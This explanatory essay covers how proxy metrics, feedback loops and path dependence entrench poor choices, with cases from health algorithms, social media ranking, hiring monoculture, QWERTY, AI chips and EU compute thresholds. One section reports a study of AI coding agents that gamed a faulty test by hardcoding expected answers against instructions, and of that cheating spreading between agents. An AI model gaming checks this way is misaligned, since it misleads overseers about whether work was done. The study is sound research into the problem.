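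Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared these scores with signs of illness in patients' records. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, so predicted costs understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of its cost predictions would not have revealed the bias.

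The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. In October 2019 New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, telling it to stop using the software unless it could show that the software did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

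The fault was fairly simple to repair once somebody had found it, because only the quantity the software predicted had to change. However, the 84% figure comes from a trial version and doesn't measure how many hospitals switched.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not follow how the scores affected later costs. Patients who miss out on extra help because of low scores may go on using little care, so their bills continue to understate their needs. Or they may need emergency hospital care, which would raise their costs and eventually their scores.

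### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies get new data much faster than hospitals do. Their ranking algorithms predict whether a user will reply to a post, share it or linger on it, and put the posts most likely to get these reactions at the top. The companies call these reactions engagement and use them as a proxy for what people want to see.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, with 806 users. The researchers collected the ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

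The tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selections slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what users wanted to see in general, but a bad one for which political tweets they wanted.

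Asking people what they want also causes problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger fell and the selection became less partisan, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better.

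A later study found a similar gap between reactions and values. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), researchers asked 715 X users about their values and found that the algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with those values. The news site 404 Media quotes the lead researcher, Ziv Epstein, who suspects that the algorithm learns a lot from replies, although they are only a small part of engagement. If he is right, people who reply to posts that outrage them will see more such posts.

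The loop is complete only if the feed also changes how people behave, and the evidence for that is mixed. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller site where researchers can build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. The feed ranked by engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Yet it didn't significantly change what users themselves posted, liked or shared.

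*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments on a simulated site, with 7,295 participants in total. Engagement ranking led people to overestimate how common moralised and emotional political posts were, and those who did so were more likely to say they would post such things themselves. But people don't always do what they say they would, so the Bluesky result is probably the better guide to behaviour over two months.

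Neither experiment could detect what happens when a platform ranks everybody's posts by engagement. People then have a reason to write whatever gets reactions. In the Bluesky experiment, most posts came from people outside the study, who had no new incentive.

The third Bluesky feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and the most prolific users. After the election, people with this feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This is some evidence that ranking by engagement is worse even from the user's point of view, though the company's revenue may depend more on time spent than on enjoyment.

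*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of a lasting change. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It didn't change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on opinions.

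Gauthier and colleagues think this asymmetry arises partly because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Users who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This persistence is mild, since anyone can unfollow an account in a second, but people apparently don't bother or don't want to. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in other ways that explain some of the asymmetry.

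Users follow accounts partly because a platform's algorithm showed them those accounts, so the algorithm also shapes what appears in their chronological feed. A company that measures its algorithm's influence by comparing the algorithmic feed with the chronological one may therefore underestimate it.

### A hundred people and one adviser

With chatbots, the behaviour that feeds back into the system could be people's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues model one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same number. In every round, each takes a new, noisy measurement. The people tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines their answers and announces the result, which the people then combine with their own measurements.

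In the model, sureness means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate. Ten equally good, independent measurements together have ten times the precision of one. The AI multiplies each person's stated precision by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂. If λ₂ is 0.1, people treat the AI's answer as though it rested on a tenth of the evidence the AI reports.

Old beliefs go from the people to the AI and back again. The AI adds up what it hears from N − 1 people at a weight of λ₁ each, and every person then takes in the total at a weight of λ₂. A round trip therefore multiplies the precision of old beliefs by

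(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

With 100 people and trust of 0.05 each way, this factor is 0.25, so the influence of old beliefs fades and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. With trust of 0.2 each way, the factor is 4. After five round trips, the first beliefs count for 1,024 times as much as they did at the start, while new measurements have only their ordinary weight. People become increasingly certain, and evidence can hardly change their minds. The threshold is a factor of 1, which for 100 people means trust of 0.1 each way.

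Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group is certain to settle on a false value, where "false" means anything other than exactly right. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error. With 100 people and trust of 0.2 each way, the final estimate would typically be off by less than a tenth as much as one person's measurement, because the errors in people's first measurements mostly cancel out. The danger is much greater if everyone starts with the same misconception, which averaging can't remove, or if the truth later changes.

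The result depends mainly on people not noticing that the AI's answers repeat their own views. They treat each answer as independent evidence, although it contains what they told the AI earlier, and the AI makes the same mistake with what they tell it. If people and the AI could leave out what they had already counted, their certainty would grow only as fast as the evidence.

The AI must also add up people's views without giving each person less weight as the group grows. If it gave each of 100 people a weight of 0.01, the factor would equal λ₂, and the threshold would be passed only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall in larger groups. They also mention that the model omits forces such as fact-checking and abilities that AI systems don't get from people.

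A further simulation carried out the process in words. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary. The instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority. Opinions converged on all four topics, which included population decline and the effects of a Supreme Court ruling on campaign money, and ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

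The mathematical model doesn't explain why opinions became extreme. On one topic, they began with an average of about 0.5, and combining them should have kept them near that value. The way the language model summarises or responds to opinions must have pushed them towards an extreme. Real people would probably converge less, because the simulated people were copies of one model and received no new evidence.

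### What the chat logs contain

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and OpenAI's models over roughly a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They were most interested in morality, politics and religion, where they thought lock-in would do the most harm.

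On those subjects, messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over the year, while messages to GPT-3.5-turbo became more diverse. Across all subjects, messages to both models became less diverse. The researchers suggest that diversity may rise as people discover more uses for a chatbot.

The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. OpenAI had trained each new version on more recent human data, so a feedback loop should reduce diversity faster after a switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could examine. They also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the change didn't come from different people joining. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards for these users, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

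A new version could have this effect without any feedback. If it is better at certain tasks, people will use it more for those tasks, and the range of subjects will shrink. The logs also record only what people wrote about, not whether they believed anything false or refused to change their minds, so they are early evidence of narrowing but hardly any evidence of lock-in.

### When everyone uses the same good model

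A shared model can do harm even without feedback. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms, each hiring one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewers or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

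Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. The algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first 65% of the time, second 17.5% of the time and third 17.5% of the time. A firm's own interviewers rank her first 55% of the time, second 22.5% of the time and third 22.5% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses interviews | Rival uses the algorithm |
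|---|---|---|
| Firm uses interviews | 42.4% | 39.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 49.1% | 41.3% |

A firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 41.3% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 42.4% if both had kept their interviewers. The chance is lower because the second firm gets no fresh opinion. If the algorithm wrongly ranks her last, both firms miss her, whereas a second set of interviewers might have noticed her.

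The loss is small in this example, and in most of Kleinberg and Raghavan's. In one case with three candidates, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less in total when both use the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's hire is worth 0.551 on average instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the interviewers, everyone gains from using it. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

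Later work is also fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), firms did best when they all used one algorithm that combined many independent ones, slightly worse when each had its own, and worst when they all shared an ordinary algorithm. The number of independent opinions therefore seems to matter more than whether firms share a ranking.

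However, these results concern the quality of the people hired. An applicant whom a shared algorithm underrates may be turned down everywhere, even if the average hire is excellent. Repeated hiring could also make the algorithm's mistakes harder to correct. If no firm hires the people it underrates, no firm will have records of them doing well, so retraining on those records won't reveal the mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan themselves warn that the harm may be hard to notice because it can continue at a low level without causing a crisis.

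### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, so one agent's output can change another's behaviour within minutes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway, usually by returning the answer the test expected.

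Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, in which a program labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work. When a note in the record said an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

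The cheat spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read all the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method. A rejected cheat still gives them the method, which is useful because no honest solution can pass.

Vaid also tested whether the cheating carried over to new tasks. Agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

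The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and left all the work unlabelled. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

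Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. The main result held for all the OpenAI models Vaid tested, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not be true of Anthropic's models in general, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

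This gaming spread without any change to the models' weights. An automatic check accepted bad work, which then became an example for the next agent. The habit survived a change of problem within one conversation but mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over, so it was hardly entrenched. It might last longer if a company stored accepted code in a shared library or trained its next model on it, but Vaid didn't test this.

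## Why a poor choice can persist after its faults are known

If a company did store its agents' cheats in a shared library, other programs would soon depend on them, and removing the cheats would mean changing those programs too. Economists have studied this kind of dependence since the 1980s, mostly in technologies that become more valuable as more people use them. They disagree about whether a market can adopt the worse of two technologies and keep using it after people know it is worse.

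### Six hospitals buy a records system

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, set out the standard model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Type R buyers naturally prefer A, type S buyers prefer B, and chance determines which type arrives next. Buyers also benefit from earlier sales of the technology they choose, perhaps because its makers have learned from experience. If *m* people have already bought A and *n* have bought B, the payoffs are:

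| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a₁ + rm | b₁ + rn |
| Type S | a₂ + sm | b₂ + sn |

Here a₁ is larger than b₁, b₂ is larger than a₂, and r and s are the value of each earlier sale to the two types of buyer. A type S buyer naturally prefers B but buys A once A's lead, m − n, exceeds (b₂ − a₂)/s.

Suppose large hospitals (type R) and small hospitals (type S) are choosing between two systems for patient records, A and B. If nobody else had bought either, a large hospital would get a benefit of 10 from A and 7.5 from B, and a small one would get the reverse. Each earlier sale of a system adds 1 to its benefit for both types. Once one system leads by three sales, both types choose it. The table shows what happens when the same six hospitals arrive in different orders.

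| Order of arrival | Buy A | Buy B |
|---|---|---|
| Three large, then three small | 6 | 0 |
| Three small, then three large | 0 | 6 |
| Alternately, starting with a large one | 3 | 3 |

In the first case, the fourth hospital is small, but it gets 10.5 from A and only 10 from B, so it buys A. That makes A even more attractive, so every later hospital will buy A too, even if it is small. In the last case, either product can still win. A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival, and sooner or later A or B will be three ahead. Counting from the first hospital, this takes nine arrivals on average.

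Reversing the outcome also gets more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by 5, a subsidy of just over 2.5 will persuade the next small hospital to buy B, but when A leads by 50, it takes more than 47.5. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which uses an earlier version of the model, adds that a large subsidy could drive out the leader instead, so a government would find it very difficult to keep both technologies in use.

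The hospitals haven't made a mistake, because A and B are equally good overall. In another of Arthur's examples, buyers do end up with the worse technology. All buyers are alike, and the first gets 10 from A or 4 from B. Suppose each sale of A adds 0.1 to the payoff for later buyers of A, and each sale of B adds 0.3 for later buyers of B. If both had the same number of users, B would be better once that number passed 30, but everyone buys A because nobody wants to be the first to buy B. The two-method laboratory has the same problem, but with a single funder instead of separate buyers.

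### When the model doesn't produce lock-in

Lock-in requires that earlier sales make a technology more attractive to later buyers. If earlier sales make no difference, each type of buyer keeps choosing its favourite and the market splits evenly. The market also stays divided if earlier sales make a technology less attractive, as with hydroelectric power, where builders use the best dam sites first and later dams cost more.

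The benefit of earlier sales must also be large enough to outweigh buyers' natural preferences. If hospitals benefited only from the first two sales, a small hospital could never get more than 9.5 from A, so it would keep buying B, which gives it at least 10.

Arthur also assumes that buyers can't wait and that nobody owns either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that an owner can often prevent the wrong outcome. In the example where B starts at 4, its owner could pay each of the first 20 buyers enough to choose it over A, at a total cost of about 63. After that, buyers would choose B without a subsidy, and the owner could recover the money from them. But if A already had 100 users, the owner would have to subsidise 54 buyers at a total cost of about 435. And if B were an open standard, nobody would have much reason to pay.

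### The evidence on the QWERTY keyboard

A 1985 article by the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the most famous example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes had arranged the keys in the 1870s to stop his machine from jamming. Offices bought QWERTY typewriters because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a different layout. A US Navy experiment during the Second World War suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days, but hardly anyone switched. David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise "on the wrong system".

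Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, attacked the evidence for this story. Their magazine version, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), describes how they eventually found a copy of the Navy report. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and after 83 hours their speed had risen 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. A group of 18 typists who got extra training on QWERTY improved by only 28%.

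But the report measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Since people improve during the first four tests, averaging them hides part of the QWERTY group's progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the starting scores was enough to cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was a naval officer at the time and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

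In the 1950s the US government commissioned a better test of the Dvorak keyboard. Ten typists trained on it for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster.

The Navy's ten-day figure clearly doesn't deserve its fame. But both experiments retrained people who already knew QWERTY, so they don't show which layout a beginner should learn, and a test with ten typists in each group could easily miss a small advantage. Studies of hand and finger movements put the difference at a few percentage points at most. Today people can change the layout of a computer keyboard in seconds, and few do. There is therefore no proof that a substantially better keyboard exists. Even if Dvorak's is slightly better, most people who already type are probably right not to relearn. Galbraith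 and Kay (2025) go further and argue that QWERTY was an efficient design from the beginning, not an accident of history.

### When persistence is a mistake

Economists use "path dependence" for the influence of past choices on present ones. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of it. First-degree path dependence is harmless. For example, people in Britain drive on the left because earlier drivers did, and the right would be no better. In the second degree, a choice turns out badly, but the people who made it couldn't have known that it would. The third degree is an avoidable error, in which people knew, or could have found out, that another option was worth the cost of reaching it, but didn't take it.

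A company can be right to keep a system that everyone who uses it knows is worse than the alternative. Suppose a better billing system would save the company £20,000 a year for five years, but switching would cost £150,000. Keeping the old system is still lock-in, but it isn't a mistake. If the cost of switching later falls to £50,000 and the company still does nothing, it is making an avoidable error. Only avoidable errors support the worry that markets and institutions keep poor choices for no good reason. Identifying them requires knowing how good the alternative is and how much it would cost to switch.

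Liebowitz and Margolis apply this test very strictly. They treat the expense of organising a switch as an ordinary cost, so if it is too high, they find no error even when a million people would gain by switching together. This makes avoidable errors rare almost by definition. Yet a government or a trade association may be able to organise the switch for much less than the users could, so it is worth asking who could do it before ruling out an error.

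### Do groups escape an inferior standard?

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA started selling machines in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours compared with Betamax's two. VHS was ahead within months. Liebowitz and Margolis use this case to dispute the common claim that VHS won despite being worse. The case also shows that a head start may not protect a product, at least while most households have yet to buy one.

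American railways changed a standard long after it was established. As *Path Dependence* explains, a track width is more valuable to a railway if its neighbours use the same one. Most railways in the South had rails five feet apart, about three inches wider than was usual in the North, so trains couldn't simply run from one network to the other. Over two days in 1886, southern railways moved the rails closer together on about 13,000 miles of track. The cartel they belonged to organised the change, which thousands of separate owners would have found much harder.

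Hossain and Morgan isolated this coordination problem in the laboratory by asking groups of people to choose repeatedly between two competing platforms, one of which was better for everyone. In 60 runs, no group got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a substantial head start, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Hossain's university, HKUST, wrote in a summary (2010) that the market always went to the superior platform.

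That conclusion was too strong. In *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, Heggedal and Helland (2012) first got the same result, then raised the payoffs for some outcomes that wouldn't occur if everybody coordinated. The change shouldn't have affected anyone's best reply to the other players, but groups stopped converging on the better platform. A later version, *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2013), also found that groups did worse when the inferior platform started with a monopoly.

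People may also hesitate to go first. Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tested a model in which players know their own gain from switching but not other players' gains, and can't switch back. Players readily followed others who had switched but were more reluctant to lead than the theory predicted. None of these experiments included retraining or old equipment, so even where coordination is the only obstacle, whether a group abandons a poor choice seems to depend on details a theorist might consider unimportant.

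### Chips that suit one kind of model

The computer scientist Sara Hooker applied similar reasoning to AI in the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. Deep learning was delayed about two decades by the lack of graphics chips, which were designed for video games. In Hooker's example, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

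The same chips can hold back ideas that need other kinds of calculation. One of Hooker's examples is capsule networks, which are designed to represent how the parts of an object fit together. They ran slowly on existing chips, so researchers couldn't easily find out how well they would work at a larger scale.

Since 2020 the chip market has become more competitive. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, TPUs, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. Companies that find Nvidia's graphics chips too expensive therefore have a known alternative. But TPUs are also built for multiplying large tables of numbers, so they suit much the same kinds of model. Graphcore, a British company whose chips had a more unusual design, struggled to find customers and sold itself to SoftBank in 2024.

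New kinds of model have done best when their designers adapted them to graphics chips. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons and a text twice as long requires about 20 billion. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. Gu and Dao had to write special code to make it run fast on graphics chips. For the next version, they reorganised the calculation to use more of the multiplications that these chips do best.

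In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. Pure Mamba models did worse than a transformer at tasks such as copying text from their prompts. A hybrid with mostly Mamba layers and a few transformer-style ones beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points across 12 standard tests, and the researchers predicted that it could generate text up to eight times faster. Several companies have since released hybrids.

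An alternative improved quickly once somebody worked on it, and developers adopted it within a few years, which weakens the case for lock-in. A better alternative may also exist among designs that need a completely different chip, but nobody will know without building the chip and spending years on its software. A company can't easily justify that for an idea with no results.

### Could AI make science harder to redirect?

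Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that science as a whole is at a local optimum. Researchers spend years learning the established methods, reviewers judge new work by them, and funders want early results. Mabrok fears that AI could deepen the commitment to present methods by making research within existing frameworks much more productive, so that scientists give up more by leaving them.

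The argument holds only if AI helps established methods more than new ones. Suppose a field gets ten results a year from its present methods, and a new approach would take five years to produce anything. The field would lose 50 results by switching. If AI triples the output of the present methods, the loss rises to 150. But if AI also speeds up development of the new approach threefold, the wait falls to 20 months and the loss is 50 again.

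AI may well favour established methods, because they provide more data and worked examples to learn from, and the narrower range of topics in AI papers fits that pattern. Mabrok says the overwhelming majority of AI research for science reinforces existing frameworks, but gives no count. The paper also offers reasons for hope. A model's training data includes approaches that scientists abandoned long ago, and a model has no career to protect. It could try those approaches on current problems far more systematically than a person could.

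Mabrok's best example of a neglected alternative comes from the theory of flight. Haithem Taha and colleagues used a 19th-century principle of mechanics to derive the lift of a wing. The pioneers of aerodynamics had access to the same tools but took a different approach. Useful alternatives are known for some problems, but one successful case doesn't show that science as a whole could have done much better.

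Another of Mabrok's examples is out of date. The paper, from April 2026, treats the Navier–Stokes problem as unsolved and suggests that it is hard partly because the equations treat a fluid as continuous when it consists of molecules. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its agents had found using the equations unchanged, without a new framework. The result still gives Mabrok some support because, according to Live Science, the proof shows that under a smooth outside force the equations can produce infinite speeds, which no real fluid can reach.

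### Delegating work without checking it

People may also come to depend on AI in ways they would collectively prefer to avoid. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for everyone. Imagine two consultants who use AI to write reports. If both check its work, each earns 3. If neither does, clients trust them less, and each earns 2. If only one checks, the other is faster and earns 4, while the careful one earns 1. Each consultant therefore earns more by not checking, whatever the other does.

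Hila also changes Arthur's formula so that quality can fall as more people adopt a technology. The value of delegating to AI when *n* people do so is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

where P is the quality of the output, C is the effort it takes, and r is the benefit of working in the same way as one more person. Suppose C is 1, r is 0.05, and quality drops from 8 to 5 as the number of users grows from zero to 100. The value to each user rises from 8 to 10, because the benefit of fitting in grows by 5 while quality falls by only 3. People therefore have more reason to delegate even as the work gets worse.

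Delegation without checks is only one possible outcome in the model. A minority of careful users may hold out, or institutions may require people to check AI's work and document its sources. Hila adds that widespread delegation could become unstable if errors accumulate. The model contains no data, so we can't use it to determine which outcome is most likely.

People already know a better alternative, which is to check important work, but it hasn't been shown that they are stuck in a state where they don't. Some evidence suggests that going back could be difficult. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may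 have caused the drop. But if the doctors did lose some skill, a clinic that gave up AI would at first do worse than it had before adopting it.

### A computing threshold in European law

Lawmakers can entrench a metric by writing it into a statute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The amount of computing is a proxy for what a model can do, and it is convenient because developers can estimate it before training ends. They commonly assume six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. By that estimate, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used about 7 × 10²³ calculations, well below the threshold, while Meta's later 405-billion-parameter version used about 4 × 10²⁵, which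 is above it.

This proxy gets worse as methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations two years later with 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold. The proxy also leaves out the computing a model uses while it answers, although extra time to reason can make a model much more capable.

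Lawmakers expected this and made the number fairly easy to change. The European Commission can amend it by a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its abilities or its number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk.

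The law therefore only weakly locks in the threshold. Politics could make it harder to change, because lowering it would bring new companies under the rules and raising it would exempt some that the public may want regulated. A threshold can also remain in use after the rule that introduced it is revoked. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later that year California used the same figure in its law on frontier models.

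Regulators could instead test directly what models can do. The Act already allows this in part, but such tests are unproven as a better legal trigger. Developers could train for the tests or dispute the results, while a computing estimate is harder to dispute. A crude number can be a sensible first filter if somebody can override it.

### What makes leaving cheaper

AI models rarely last long enough to become entrenched. Developers replace them every few months, and a customer can often switch models by editing a few lines of code and repeating some tests. Some users still resist. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying users within days, even though an earlier update to the model had become notorious for flattering people. A better model for most purposes was known, and these users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed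 the change by only about six months, until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT the following February.

AI also makes it easier to move away from old software. Google's advertising business had stored many identifiers as 32-bit numbers, which allow only about four billion values, and changing them meant finding and editing code across a huge system. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes how three developers did 39 of these migrations in a year. A language model generated about 74% of the code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as it would have by hand. Models have become much better at programming since then, so they would probably save more time today.

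For the company with the billing system, a fall of that size would cut the cost of switching from £150,000 to £75,000, less than the £100,000 that switching would save over five years. Keeping the old system would then be an avoidable error. But cheap programming also lets companies build more software around whatever they already use. Rewriting code doesn't retrain staff, end a long contract or convince a regulator that the new system is safe, so the saving will be smaller where those are the main costs.

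Competition gives customers alternatives. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies in 2025 and found that only 11% had changed their supplier of language models in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. But the firm also estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% by mid-2025. New spending evidently didn't all go to the early leader, whereas in Arthur's model it would have after lock-in.

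This is good evidence that customers aren't locked in to one supplier, but much weaker evidence that they aren't locked in to one method. Customers who switch between leading companies usually get another large neural network, trained on similar text and selected with many of the same benchmarks.

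## Ways to keep alternatives open, and what they cost

A customer can switch to a different method only if somebody has kept one going, which costs money long before anyone knows whether they will need it. Most remedies for narrow metrics have a similar upfront cost, and each deals with only part of the problem. For example, a better test would not lead the two-method laboratory to fund B, and people could still game the test even if B had a budget.

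### Several metrics and a human reader

The most common advice is to use more than one metric. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend a "slate" of metrics, together with first-hand accounts from users and advice from the people a system affects. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which used to base bonuses on billable hours alone and then adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. A lawyer can easily pad hours, but it is harder to pad them while also impressing clients and trainees. Thomas and Uminsky don't report whether the firm's work improved.

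A second metric helps most if its errors differ from the first's. In the earlier calculation with a thousand candidates, only half of the winner's score was real. If you average two metrics with equally large but independent errors, two thirds of the winner's score is real, and the winner is worth 2.6 instead of 2.3. If the two metrics have the same errors, you gain nothing. The American bank Wells Fargo treated sales of extra products to existing customers as a sign of lasting relationships, and staff under pressure opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Counting new accounts as well would have been useless, because the same fraud raises that number, but counting the accounts that customers actually used would have been much better.

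People can also notice faults that nobody thought to measure. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-marking software, used in at least 22 US states, that gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish containing enough sophisticated words. A teacher would spot such an essay immediately, but teachers' time is expensive, which is presumably why the states use software.

*Avoid being misled by single metrics when evaluating AI-driven evidence summaries* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes an experiment in which four language models searched a database of evidence and wrote summaries to answer 520 questions from conservation workers. Three different models came first, depending on the metric. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, with sources supporting over 90% of its statements, but it searched least and found only about half of the relevant evidence. The others found between 65% and 73%. When asked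 about deliberate fires in North American forests, Gemini correctly described the effects on amphibians but missed the evidence on trees, and a forester reading the summary could not easily have noticed the omission.

Averaging the metrics would hide this trade-off, since a model that scores 90 for accuracy and 50 for coverage has the same average as one that scores 70 for both. Thomas and Uminsky therefore advise against combining a slate of metrics into one score. But a company that has to pick one model must weigh the metrics against each other. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) points out that reporting every available metric doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to justify which ones count.

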